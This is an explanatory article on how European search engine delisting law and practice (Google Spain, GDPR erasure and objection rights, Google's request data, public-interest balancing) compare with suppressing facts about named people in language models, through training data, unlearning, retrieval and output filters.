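# What search engine delisting teaches about suppressing information on a named person in language models

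## How search delisting works and how a language model comes to talk about a person

Search engine delisting is a remedy in European law that lets a person ask a search engine to remove a particular link from the results for their name. If the request succeeds, the page stays online, and searches on other words still find it. Europeans have been able to make these requests since May 2014.

People now make the same kind of request about chatbots. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word, and it composes its own answers to questions about a person. Someone who finds a false or long-outdated claim about themselves in those answers may well want the company to stop the chatbot from making it. Delisting a link and blocking a chatbot's claim are both forms of person-specific suppression, meaning any measure that stops a system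 from giving some or all information about one identified person. Search engines have practiced it for more than twelve years. How much that experience helps with chatbots depends a good deal on how each system connects a fact to a name.

### The Google Spain case

In January and March 1998, *La Vanguardia*, a daily newspaper widely read in Catalonia, printed announcements naming Mario Costeja González in connection with a real-estate auction held as part of proceedings to recover social security debts. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still returned links to the two newspaper pages. He complained to the Spanish data protection authority. He argued that the proceedings had been settled for years and that any mention of them was now irrelevant. He wanted the newspaper to remove or alter the pages and Google to stop linking to them in results for his name.

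The regulator rejected his complaint against the newspaper, because the Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs had ordered the announcements so that as many bidders as possible would see them. It upheld his complaint against Google. Google challenged the decision in court, and the Spanish judges referred the questions of European law to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, which answered them on 13 May 2014.

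In that judgment, *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the CJEU held that a search engine processes personal data when it collects, stores, organises and makes them available, even if the pages were already public and their content is unchanged. The court rejected Google's argument that it indexed everything on the web without picking out personal data, and that it neither knew of the data nor controlled them. Because Google decides why and how it processes the data, it is a controller, the organisation that has to answer a person's request. Spanish law applied even though the American parent company ran the search engine and the Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising, because the advertising paid for the search engine.

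Google also argued that people should send their requests to the publisher, who had made the information public and could judge whether it was lawful. The CJEU rejected this for practical reasons: other sites can easily copy the information, some publishers are outside the reach of EU law, and a newspaper may have an exemption for journalism that a search engine does not. The judges also saw a separate harm in search itself, because searching a name gathers scattered facts into "a structured overview" of a person, from which any stranger can build a profile, and brings readers to pages they would not otherwise have found.

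That harm explains why the remedy is narrow. The search engine must remove the link from the results of a search on the person's name, but it need not remove the page from its service, and the publisher need not do anything. The person does not have to show that the information is false, unlawfully published or damaging, because even accurate information can become irrelevant or excessive over time. In Costeja González's case, the CJEU relied on the sensitivity of the announcements and the sixteen years since their publication, but left the Spanish court to check whether the public had a special interest in finding them.

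The judgment also set a starting point for the balancing test, the weighing of a person's privacy against the public's interest in finding the information. Privacy prevails "as a rule", with exceptions such as a person's role in public life. By contrast, the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, gives privacy and freedom of expression equal weight and decides based on the circumstances, as Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) point out in *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe*. Regulators and search companies have since had to turn the judgment's wording into criteria for actual requests.

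### Articles 17 and 21 of the GDPR

The CJEU was interpreting a directive from 1995. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, replaced it and put the right to erasure, also called the right to be forgotten, into an article of its own. Under *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), a controller must erase a person's data without undue delay if any one of six grounds applies:

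- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it had;
- the person withdraws the consent on which the processing rested, and no other legal basis remains;
- the person objects under Article 21 and no overriding grounds stand against the objection;
- the processing was unlawful;
- EU or national law requires the erasure;
- the controller collected the data while offering an online service to a child.

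The right has five exceptions. A controller may keep data to the extent that it needs them for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or a public task, for public health, for archiving, research or statistics, or for legal claims.

Many of these grounds and exceptions hardly matter for search. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues joint guidance for Europe's data protection authorities, reviewed each of them in its *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020). Withdrawal of consent is an unlikely ground, because nobody gave the search engine consent. Most of the exceptions also fit search badly. A law may require a newspaper or a public register to publish something, but it is hard to think of one that requires a search engine to do so. Public health is also unlikely to depend on whether a page appears under one person's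 name, since other search terms still bring it up. In most disputes, the remaining exception is freedom of expression and information.

*Article 21 Right to object* (2016) probably helps the requester more. It covers processing based on a public task or on a controller's "legitimate interests", the legal basis search engines generally rely on. The person gives reasons relating to their particular situation, such as a search result that hurts their job applications. The controller must then stop the processing unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests. Under the old directive, the person had to show compelling grounds. The EDPB explains that the GDPR reversed the burden of proof, so a search engine that cannot show such grounds must delist. The EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026), a factsheet for search companies, applies this to an adult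 who wants to hide an embarrassing forum post they wrote at fourteen. Having been a child at the time is a valid reason to object, and the search engine should remove the link unless an exception applies.

Article 21 may matter just as much for chatbots. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that AI companies already often base their training on legitimate interests, although lawyers have disputed whether they can. A proposed addition to the GDPR would confirm that they can. If training and operating a model rest on that basis, the right to object applies too. The proposal is not law. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but according to Cornelißen, the European Parliament will probably not settle its own before February 2027.

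### How a search engine hides one page for one name

A search engine answers queries from an index prepared in advance, usually an inverted index, which maps each term to the pages containing it. Vilella and Ruffo (2025), in *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten*, define the entry for a term *t* as the set of pairs (*j*, *P*), where *j* is the number identifying a document that contains *t* and *P* lists the positions at which *t* occurs there. The search engine can use these positions to favour pages where the words of a query appear close together.

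Take an invented web of three pages. Page A is a newspaper archive from 1998: "Auction in Girona, house of Ana Ruiz, notary Luis Ruiz." Page B comes from a professional directory and concerns a different woman of the same name: "Ana Ruiz, architect, Girona." Page C gives the rules for an auction in Girona. Without the positions, and leaving out some of the words, the index looks like this:

| Term | Pages |
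|---|---|
| ana | A, B |
| luis | A |
| ruiz | A, B |
| auction | A, C |
| girona | A, B, C |
| architect | B |

For the query "Ana Ruiz" the search engine looks up both terms and keeps the pages that stand in both rows, A and B. Now the woman in the auction notice wins a delisting request for page A. The simplest way to carry it out is a second, much shorter table that pairs names with addresses, here "Ana Ruiz" with page A. The search engine consults it last:

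results(*q*) = pages that contain every term of *q*, minus pages delisted for a name in *q*

A search for "Ana Ruiz" now returns only page B. "Auction Girona" still returns A and C, and "Luis Ruiz" still returns A, so people looking into the auction or the notary still find the same pages.

Editing the index itself would be cruder. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes removing unwanted information from a search engine as updating or deleting the relevant index entries. But if the operator deleted page A from the row for "ruiz", the page would disappear for the notary as well. This is over-blocking, which means suppressing more than was justified. The EDPB says that delisting leaves the data in the search engine's index and cache and on the source website. It reserves full erasure for exceptional cases, such as when a search engine ignores a publisher's instruction not to index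 a page.

Modern search engines are more complex than this sketch. They rank their results, and many also convert pages and queries into lists of numbers and match them by closeness, so a query can find a page that shares none of its words. The output is still a list of addresses, and the operator can remove an address however the list was produced.

The address also helps identify the person. Two women in the example are called Ana Ruiz, but the search engine never has to distinguish between them because the requester has specified page A. If the decision turns out to be wrong, the operator can restore the link by deleting one line.

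### Where a chatbot's statement comes from

Suppose a chatbot writes that Ana Ruiz lost a house at auction in 1998. It could have produced this claim in several ways, and a reader usually cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

It may have come from the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model writes. A model can have hundreds of billions of them. Training text comes largely from the web. Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues (2023), in *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models*, cite GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for which pages from the public web archive Common Crawl made up 60% of the training data. Such pages can easily include an online newspaper archive. During training, a program adjusts the weights little by little so that the model gets better at predicting the next word of these texts. This process doesn't create a row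 for Ana Ruiz or a record of which page supplied what. If the model has learned a fact about her, that fact is spread across weights that the model also uses for everything else.

It is nevertheless possible to test for such facts. Staufer treats a piece of personal data in a model as a triple of person, property and value, such as Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, Paris. The test puts the true value and a set of false ones into the same sentence and computes for each version

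−Σ log *p*(*wₜ* | *w*₁ … *wₜ*₋₁),

which is low when the model gives each word *wₜ* a high probability after the words before it. A correction removes the advantage of values that are likely for anybody. (Paris is a common birthplace.) If the true value still comes first, the association counts as learned. Staufer ran this for 200 people on 15 models, with between 410 million and 70 billion weights, and found more learned facts in larger models and for people with a larger presence on the web. Obscurity is only partial protection, though. Staufer also cites research in which models were more likely to reproduce rare passages of their training text word for word.

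A model may also talk about a person through retrieval. Many chatbots fetch web pages or documents when a user asks a question, and the model draws on them in its answer. The sentence about the auction may then be a paraphrase of page A, even if the model's weights contain nothing about Ana Ruiz. This case is the closest to ordinary search, and a provider could apply delisting decisions to it, though imperfectly, because delisting depends on a name in the query. If a user asks about auctions in Girona in 1998, the chatbot's search may properly find page A, and the answer may then mention her.

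The user may also have supplied the information. If someone pastes in a letter about Ana Ruiz and asks for a summary, the chatbot repeats what the letter contains. It can also guess at things the letter doesn't state. Staufer reports an experiment in which large models inferred traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. Providers may use conversations to train later models, and a private letter could then leave traces in the weights.

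Finally, the chatbot may have made the statement up. A model produces likely sequences of words, and a likely sequence about a real person can be false even if no source contained the falsehood. In April 2024, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question, word for word, about a deceased professor of medicinal chemistry in two separate conversations. The answers differed, and both were wrong about details such as the date of death. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the example still shows why a right to erasure is hard to apply to made-up statements. If the false date changes from one conversation to the next, there may be no stored falsehood to erase.

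One answer can mix these origins. A chatbot that fetches pages A and B could treat the two women as one person and report that the architect Ana Ruiz lost her house, a claim that appears on neither page.

Zhang and colleagues argue that companies that train language models are data controllers for much the same reasons as Google was. They gather personal data from the web for their own purposes, which differ from those of the original publishers, and they make the data easier to find and connect. That seems right for the training and the answers, but the status of the weights is more contentious. Staufer recounts that the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark consider a model to store statistical relations between fragments of text, and no personal data. The EDPB holds that a model trained on personal data cannot always count as anonymous, so its provider has to assess whether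 someone could extract the data by reasonably likely means. If Hamburg and Denmark are right, a person can object to what a chatbot writes but has no right to have the underlying model changed.

### Where a provider can intervene

A provider has four places at which to act. It can remove text about a person from the training data before it trains a model. It can alter the weights of a model it has already trained. It can keep certain pages out of retrieval. Or it can put an output filter behind the model, a separate program that checks the text and stops or changes it before the user sees it. (Providers can also give the model standing instructions not to discuss someone, which serves much the same purpose as a filter but relies on the model to comply.) Which of these can help depends on where the statement came from:

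| Origin of the statement | Training data | Weights | Retrieval | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Next model only | Yes, imperfectly | No | Yes |
| Retrieved page | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| User's own text | No | No | No | Yes |
| Invention | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The entries marked "partly" reflect measures that reduce invention but don't rule it out. A provider can train a model to decline when it has little information, and a good retrieved page can supply the correct fact in place of a guess, but the model can still invent something new. Cleaning the training data is also imperfect because, as Zhang and colleagues note, personal data can remain there even after companies try to remove them.

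The output filter is quick to install and is the only measure that can reach every row, but it has to recognise the statement from the text alone. A search engine checks both a name and a web address, while a filter that checks only for "Ana Ruiz" will block statements about the architect as well as the woman in the auction notice.

### Three meanings of removal

The GDPR uses the single word "erasure" for what a person can demand. In search, the word has come to include delisting, which leaves the data on the newspaper's server and in Google's index. With language models, it can mean quite different things.

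Delisting removes the link to the newspaper's page from search results for Ana Ruiz's name. The statement about her stays on that page, in the newspaper's words.

When a provider suppresses an output, it blocks the statement before it reaches the user but does not change the model. Staufer stresses that content filters do not remove memorised material from the model and may not be enough to stop it leaking. A user who rewords the question or leaves out the person's name may get past the filter.

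Unlearning tries to change the model itself so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. The sure way is to retrain the model from scratch without those data, but this is very expensive for a large model, so most research looks for cheaper ways to change the weights. These methods come without guarantees, and Staufer cites several studies in which supposedly removed information came back after further training or cleverly built prompts. Even perfect unlearning would leave page A unchanged, and a chatbot with web search could fetch it the next day and write the same sentence about Ana Ruiz again.

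## The requests: who files them, how many, and what they must identify

The fullest account of delisting in practice comes from Google. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) analyses the requests that Europeans sent to Google Search between 30 May 2014, when the company began delisting, and 31 May 2019. In that period, 502,648 requesters asked Google to delist 3,231,694 web addresses (URLs). The second count is much larger because one request can list many URLs, and press reports sometimes confuse the two.

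### Google's study of its own requests

Each record in the data gives the requester's name, email address and country, the URLs submitted, Google's decision on each URL, and the dates of the request and the decision. From 22 January 2016, the staff who reviewed requests also labelled every URL by the type of website, the information on the page and the kind of requester. The breakdowns by requester and content therefore cover only the last three years and a few months of the five-year totals.

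All twenty authors worked at Google. To protect the requesters, they published neither the URLs nor a labelled sample, so nobody outside the company can repeat their analysis. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the standards of reproducible science. The reviewers who labelled the URLs also made the delisting decisions. Still, outside researchers have had much less data. An earlier team led by Minhui Xue studied 283 delisted URLs that media outlets had made public, and 221 of those concerned sexual assault, murder, terrorism or other crimes. In Google's data, crime and professional wrongdoing together account for only about 17% of the URLs people asked to have delisted, which suggests that the URLs the media chose to reveal exaggerate how much delisting concerns crime.

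People asked Google to delist about 282,000 URLs in the first two months, but from January 2015 the average settled at about 47,000 a month. Fewer new requesters arrived over time, with 35% of all requesters first applying in the first year and 14% in the fifth.

Google gave every request to at least one human reviewer and automated none of the decisions. During the first two months, the median time to a decision was 85 days, because the reviewers were still working out what counted as inaccurate, irrelevant or excessive. After January 2017, the median was six days. The GDPR typically gives a controller one month, which can be extended by two more. Bertram and colleagues estimated that the reviews took thousands of hours. Google still describes the process as a manual review in its running report, *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*.

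### Who asks

Most requests concern ordinary people. The reviewers sorted requesters into six groups, with these shares of the URLs requested since January 2016:

| Requester | Share of URLs |
|---|---|
| Private individual | 84.3% |
| Minor | 5.6% |
| Public figure outside government | 4.0% |
| Politician or government official | 3.5% |
| Company | 2.2% |
| Someone acting for a dead person | 0.4% |

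"Private individual" was the default label for anyone who didn't fit another group, so the 84.3% probably includes some people with a modest public role. Companies also filed requests, but Google never delists anything for them under this right.

The thousand most active requesters, 0.2% of the total, submitted 16.3% of all URLs. Most of them were law firms and reputation management agencies, which clients pay to improve what others find about them online. The most active requester submitted 8,222 URLs. But 35% of requesters submitted only one URL, and three quarters submitted five or fewer.

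The thousand also succeeded more often than everyone else. They submitted 16.3% of the URLs and obtained 23.4% of all delistings. Google delisted 44.5% of URLs overall, so their success rate was about 64%, against about 41% for the rest. Professionals may write better requests, or they may only take on cases they expect to win. The published figures don't show which, but either way a person who files alone seems to be at some disadvantage.

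National practices also affect which pages people ask to delist. France, Germany and the United Kingdom accounted for half of the URLs. News pages made up 33% of the URLs from Italy and 26% of those from the UK, compared with 12% from France and 10.5% from Germany, where newspapers tend to leave out the names of people in crime reports. Spain stood out for its share of government pages, which was 10.4%. Spanish law requires public bodies to publish certain notices that name people. One Spaniard asked Google to delist three URLs for an official summons over a tax debt, a case similar to that of Costeja González.

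Most of these disputes are local. Of the thirty news sites targeted most often, 28 received over 87% of their requests from the country where they are headquartered. The other two were Irish newspapers that also drew many requests from the UK. Reviewers therefore need to know something about local courts, newspapers and public figures, in many languages.

The pages people ask to hide also depend on what other websites publish. Directories that list names, addresses and phone numbers made up 16% of the URLs, but their share dropped steeply after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. Four fifths of the previously targeted directory sites received no further requests. Google's researchers checked 500 of the most requested of these and found only 54.6% still online, and pages that no longer exist don't need to be delisted.

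### Mistakes and forged papers

A person who wants a link delisted has to prove their identity with a document, which need not be government-issued. They must also list the exact URLs and the searches that lead to them, and briefly explain how each page relates to them. Google rejected 25.8% of the requests filed since reviewers began labelling them in 2016 because of the requester's own errors, not for reasons of public interest. Some people named pages that were not in Google's index. Others entered "facebook.com" instead of the address of a particular profile, or sent shortened links, which Google does not index.

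Some requesters lied. One man had two convictions for domestic violence from the previous five years. He told Google that the first was "spent", meaning that under local law it no longer counted against him, and that every page on his list was about that conviction. He didn't mention the second, which was not spent. The reviewers noticed and rejected the request.

In another case, a businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent Google documents as evidence that a court had acquitted him, and reviewers delisted 150 URLs. He later asked Google to delist pages about another conviction, for forging court documents about his acquittal. The reviewers then rechecked his original documents, found that they were forged, and restored all 150 URLs.

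Both frauds were discovered because a reviewer could check the requester's story against other evidence. In the first case, the pages themselves were enough. In the second, Google had kept a record of the delisted URLs and could restore them.

### The numbers in 2025 and 2026

Google now receives more requests than it did during the years of the study. *Overshared online* (2025), a compilation of Google's figures by Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, gives 178,000 requests in 2021, 147,000 in 2022 and close to 180,000 in 2024. The 2024 requests covered more than 800,000 URLs. Between January and mid-October 2026, Europeans sent Google 246,600 requests, over a third more than in all of 2024, according to *„Efekt Brzoski” działa. Polacy coraz częściej żądają wymazania z Google* (2026), an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita. Those requests covered 729,000 URLs, or about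 77,000 a month, compared with 47,000 a month during the years of the study.

The average request has shrunk from between four and five URLs in 2024 to about three in 2026. The work per request has not fallen as much, because someone still has to check each new requester's identity and story.

Demand can shift quickly, as it did in Sweden. Swedes requested the delisting of 96,900 URLs in the five years that Bertram and colleagues studied, and of nearly 200,000 in 2024 alone. About 130,000 of the 2024 URLs were directory pages, a type of site that had declined in the statistics after 2018.

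Poland has also had a surge. Polskie Radio, in *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026), reported that requests from Poles rose from roughly 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, but these figures count URLs, not requests. Rzeczpospolita gives the same figure for 2024 and a slightly lower one, 23,400, for 2025. For 2026 up to mid-October, it counts 16,100 URLs in 4,800 requests. At that pace the year would end at around 20,000 URLs, below the 2025 total, although the monthly count rose in the autumn, from 1,159 URLs in July to 2,056 in September. Specialists quoted by the newspaper credit the increase to Rafał Brzoska, the head of the parcel company InPost, who has campaigned loudly against deepfakes and scam advertisements.

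Microsoft's search engine, Bing, handles far fewer requests. Microsoft's *“Right to be Forgotten” Requests* lists 9,453 requests for 46,510 URLs in the first half of 2026, including a handful from Russia, which has a similar law. The UK accounts for 45% of those URLs. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 9,214 requests for 55,189 URLs. Copyright holders asked Microsoft to remove 254.7 million URLs from Bing's results in the first half of 2026, over five thousand times as many as the delisting requests covered in the same period.

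Microsoft's cumulative count of URLs since 2014 fell from 434,592 at the end of 2025 to 374,766 six months later, so the company must have revised its figures or made a mistake. In 2017, Google stopped counting spam requests submitted with automated tools. *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes* records that Google found an error in December 2019 and cut its totals by 65,063 URLs and 4,056 requests. If the same error affected the five-year study, its total is about 2% too high.

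### What to point to when there is no web address

Someone who objects to a chatbot's answer can't file the same request, because the answer has no address. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has adapted the form. A person goes to its privacy portal and chooses the option to remove personal data from ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a help page, lists what they must then supply:

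- the personal details that appear in the answers, such as a name, email address or phone number;
- links to particular chats in which they appear;
- detailed reasons for removal;
- proof of identity, for example a government-issued document;
- an email address for replies.

OpenAI also advises people to include any URLs the chats refer to, which helps when ChatGPT took the information from the web. People can apply without a ChatGPT account, and an authorised representative can apply for them.

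OpenAI's identity check and its request for reasons carry over from search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Submit Your Right To Be Forgotten Requests With Bing Now* (2014), a news item on Bing's first form, lists name, proof of residence, the URL and the reason for removing it. Bing also asked whether the requester was a public figure, which OpenAI does not. In place of the URL, OpenAI asks for a detail about the person and a chat in which it came up. A request could conceivably target four things, and each has its own problem.

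A prompt, the question a user typed, is the easiest thing to specify in a request, but blocking a single prompt is nearly useless. If OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from answering "Who is Ana Ruiz from Girona?", the next user could ask "What happened to Ana Ruiz's house?"

Identifying an answer is not much better. A chat link preserves one answer to one question, and the chatbot may word the next one differently or get it wrong in a new way, as it did when Zhang and colleagues asked twice for the professor's date of death. The link is still valuable evidence, because it shows a reviewer that the chatbot produced the statement and in what context.

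A requester's name is a stable identifier, but blocking it would suppress almost everything about them, including harmless or useful facts, along with statements about other people with the same name.

The remaining option is for the request to identify a fact, such as that Ana Ruiz lost a house at auction. The fact is what the requester objects to, and it can be narrow enough that suppressing it doesn't affect other information. But the provider has to recognise it in any wording. This is simple for a phone number, because the digits stay the same. It is harder for the auction, because a sentence like "her home went under the hammer" contains neither "house" nor "auction".

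OpenAI's form combines two of these, with the detail as the target and the chat as evidence. This seems sensible, but OpenAI still has to decide how much to remove beyond the example. That question doesn't arise with a delisting request, because the URL and the name determine the scope of the removal.

Requesters must also find the problem before they can file the form. On a search engine, they can search for their own name and read the list of results. Bertram and colleagues report that a fifth of the correctly filed URLs led to pages whose content didn't mention the requester by name. The search engine had connected these pages to the requester in some other way, such as through a name in the web address, and the requester could see the connection and object to it. ChatGPT provides no such list. People see only the answers to questions they think to ask, and an employer who asks a different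 question may read something about a person that the person has never seen.

It is also unclear how many people make such requests. In *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), OpenAI counts 751,976 deletion requests and 76,626 correction requests worldwide for 2024, but it does not separate those about ChatGPT's answers, which were probably a small part. OpenAI granted over 98% of the deletion requests at least in part, took less than 72 hours on average, and gives failure to verify an account as an example of why it refused some. That fits people deleting their own accounts and chats much better than it fits disputes about privacy and the public interest.

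### Testing which facts a model ties to a person

In principle, a provider could draw up the missing list by testing the model. Staufer built WikiMem to do this after noticing that unlearning research usually starts from a known set of data to remove, and that nobody had worked out how to find that set for a particular person.

WikiMem is built from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. Staufer took 243 properties that Wikidata records for people, from occupation and spouse to blood type and criminal convictions, and prepared more than 5,000 sentence templates for them, such as "[person] was born in [place]". Each property also has 100 values, taken at random from other people's entries, as false values that the true one must outrank.

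Besides correcting for values that are likely for anybody, the score has to allow for hints in the name itself. A Spanish-sounding name makes Spanish citizenship more probable even if the model has learned nothing about the person. The full formula is:

*s*(*h*, *v*) = [NLL(*h*₀, *v*) − NLL(*h*, *v*)] − α × average of [NLL(*h*₀, *v*) − NLL(*h̃*, *v*)]

NLL is the negative log-likelihood, the sum introduced in the previous section. It is low when the model assigns a sentence high probability. *h* is the person's name and *v* is the value under test. *h*₀ is a generic phrase such as "this person". Each *h̃* is a garbled version of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe", and the average is over all the garbled versions.

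Staufer sets α to 1, and then the formula becomes simpler than it looks. The generic phrase appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out:

*s*(*h*, *v*) = average of NLL(*h̃*, *v*) − NLL(*h*, *v*)

The score measures how much more likely the value is after the real name than after similar names. Dropping the generic phrase loses nothing, because a value that is likely for anybody is also likely after a garbled name.

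Here is how it might turn out for the architect Ana Ruiz, with invented numbers and only three candidate occupations:

| Value | NLL with "Ana Ruiz" | Average NLL with garbled names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| notary | 7.0 | 7.4 | 0.4 |
| architect | 4.5 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

Before the correction, "teacher" would win with the lowest NLL. Afterwards "architect" comes first, and the test counts the association as learned.

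A second measure says how strong the association is. It starts from the winner's lead over the best false value, here 3.5 − 0.4 = 3.1, and compares this with the leads and deficits of all the candidates:

*z* = (Δ − μ) / σ

Δ is the winner's lead, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the margins by which each candidate leads or trails its strongest rival. A high *z* means that the true value is far ahead of the other candidates.

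Staufer picked 100 people with a large web presence and 100 with a small one, judged by the views, length and number of language editions of their Wikipedia articles. The experiment covered five properties: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. Each property had one plain sentence and ten paraphrases, and an association counted as learned only if the true value came first in all eleven. By that standard, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, had learned 38.8% of the associations for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others.

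Under a more lenient standard, where one successful wording out of eleven is enough, the rate for the well-known group rises above 80% for every property. So whether the model produces a fact can depend on how someone phrases the question, which is another reason why a request that targets one prompt achieves so little. Staufer suggests that the lenient standard may be the right one in law, because what matters under the GDPR is what people can retrieve by reasonably likely means. That seems persuasive, since an employer who wants to know about a job applicant can easily try eleven wordings.

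The rate rose with model size at first and then levelled off, and in the Pythia family the 12-billion-weight model did slightly worse than a smaller one. The strength of associations kept growing, from 2.73 in the smallest model to 3.77 in the largest, so size seems to strengthen associations more than it adds new ones. Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights, had learned unexpectedly little. Staufer questioned it by hand about five of the lesser-known people, with hints from their Wikipedia pages, and got only generalities. Its developer may have filtered the training data or removed duplicates. If so, a provider can reduce what a model knows about private people before anyone complains.

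Training a model to follow instructions, which turns a text predictor into something like a chatbot, raised the rates for every property except sex or gender, for which the rate fell almost to zero. Staufer suspects that developers had added safety constraints for that property. A chatbot that avoids a topic may therefore look as if it never learned about it.

The test is not yet a practical tool for requesters. All the sentences were in English, and some followed Wikidata's stilted phrasing, which can lower a model's score for grammatical reasons. All 200 people were in Wikidata, so even the "lesser-known" group was better documented than most people who write to Google. The models were open ones with at most 70 billion weights, considerably less capable than the chatbots people use today. In theory, a tester can reconstruct the necessary probabilities for a closed model through repeated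 queries, but an ordinary person is unlikely to manage it. The provider could run the test far more easily.

The provider would also need to know what to test for, because WikiMem only checks values that somebody supplies. It cannot discover that a model links Ana Ruiz to an auction. The value does not have to be true, so a man whom a chatbot has called a fraudster could submit "fraud" and learn whether the model consistently links it to his name or probably just generated it in that one answer.

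Namesakes remain a problem because a result for "Ana Ruiz" may concern the architect, the woman in the auction notice or a mixture of the two. Staufer tried to specify the person by putting up to four other facts, such as nationality and birthplace, before the test sentence. This lowered the measured rates in every model, probably because the extra context makes more continuations plausible and the true one stands out less. A requester who adds such details to avoid confusion could therefore make it harder to show that the model contains any information about them.

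## How a request is weighed against the public interest

A person can identify exactly the right page and still fail to get it delisted, because other people may have good reason to find it. The CJEU only outlined the balancing test in 2014. Later that year, the Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities until the EDPB replaced it, set out criteria for applying the test in its *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Court of Justice* (2014). The Working Party said that no single criterion decides a case and that the authorities could add others.

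The EDPB considers these criteria still usable under the GDPR. But because the GDPR reverses the burden of proof, they apply only once the search engine has given compelling grounds for keeping the link.

### Role, content, age and source

According to Bertram and colleagues, Google's reviewers consider four things: the validity of the request, the identity of the requester, the content of the page and its source.

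Validity takes the least judgement. Besides listing exact URLs, the requester must have a connection with the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland.

A requester's identity matters mainly because of their role in public life. The law firm Fieldfisher notes in a commentary on the Working Party's guidelines that officials, business people and members of regulated professions can have such a role without being public figures. For example, a dentist may be unknown outside one town, but patients there still have an interest in a malpractice ruling.

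A requester's role counts against them only if the information relates to that role. In one example from the EDPB's factsheet, a high-ranking official wants to hide an article about a recent corruption scandal in their own office, and the search engine may refuse. Google likewise refused a request from someone with a significant position at a major company to delist an article about their long prison sentence for attempted fraud. But it delisted nude images of someone who had once worked for an adult webcam site and had since changed careers. A few performers who still worked in the industry filed most of the other requests about adult sites, and Google usually refused those.

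People can also weaken their own claim to privacy. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a German television actor, known for playing a police superintendent, who was arrested at the Munich beer festival with 0.23 grams of cocaine. The newspaper Bild put the story on its front page, and German courts banned further publication. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found that the ban violated the publisher's freedom of expression, partly because the arrest took place in public and the actor had talked about his private life in interviews. A search engine can't rely on this ruling as fully as a newspaper can. The EDPB points out that the court may decide differently for search engines, because they mainly help people find what others have published, while freedom of expression exists to protect the work of publishers.

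A delisting request carries more weight when it involves a minor. One requester had given an interview after surviving a terrorist attack. Google usually gives less protection to material that people chose to publish about themselves, but it delisted this interview because the survivor was a minor and the subject was sensitive.

Reviewers ask how private the content is and whether it is still current. The EDPB's examples of outdated information include contact details on the website of a firm the person has left, and a notice left online after the legal period for publishing it ended. Information about a minor offence from long ago also favours delisting if it still harms the person. In one anonymised case that Google publishes, it delisted a 2003 article about a family's living conditions for every family member mentioned.

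Information isn't delisted just because it is old. Google kept four URLs, including two documents from the 1980s, about historical events in a South American country. The requester, who had taken part in the events, argued that the pages put their own and their family's physical and psychological stability at risk. Google also kept four news articles about a person sentenced in 2006 to seven years in prison for raping and sexually abusing a relative and two other minors. Its reasons included the severity of the crime and the time since the sentence had ended, so Google apparently didn't count the time from the conviction.

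The source of a page also helps indicate whether the public has an interest in it. When a law requires an authority to publish something, the EDPB takes this as a sign that the public should have access to it. But the law binds the publisher, and the search engine must still decide whether to show the page in searches for the person's name. Of the pages people asked it to delist, Google delisted 19.1% of those from government sites, 34.5% of news pages, and about 53% of directory and social media pages. The rates differ even more among government sites, with 6.5% for the British company register and 58.4% for the official bulletin of the Madrid region. The British register lists company directors, while Spanish bulletins may carry notices about private people's debts. The source therefore seems to matter mostly because it tends to indicate what kind of content the page contains.

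### Criminal records and other sensitive data

The GDPR prohibits processing data about a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. It also restricts processing data about criminal offences. A search engine could hardly operate if it had to apply these rules to every page in advance, since it would have to examine the whole web for sensitive details.

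The CJEU addressed this problem in a French case involving four requesters. Its press release, *The prohibition on processing certain categories of sensitive personal data applies also* (2019), describes what the links led to: a satirical photomontage of a female politician, articles naming a man as public relations officer of the Church of Scientology, reports of a judicial investigation into a male politician, and reports of another man's sentence for sexually assaulting minors. The French regulator had declined to order Google to delist any of the links.

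In *GC and Others* (Case C-136/17, 2019), the CJEU held that the special rules bind search engines, but only once somebody files a request. It reasoned that a search engine is responsible for showing the link under a person's name, not for the data appearing on somebody else's page.

Once someone requests delisting, the test is stricter than for ordinary data. The search engine must in principle delist the page unless the link is "strictly necessary" to protect the freedom of information of people who search for the name. It may also refuse if the requester has manifestly made the information public, although the requester can still object on grounds relating to their particular situation.

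The CJEU counted information about an investigation or a trial as criminal data even if the court later acquitted the person. If a page describes an earlier stage of the proceedings and is no longer up to date, the search engine must consider:

- how serious the offence was;
- how the proceedings went and ended;
- how much time has passed;
- whether the person has a public role, and how they have behaved in the past;
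- how strong the public's interest is when the request arrives;
- what the publication contains and how it presents the matter;
- how it affects the person.

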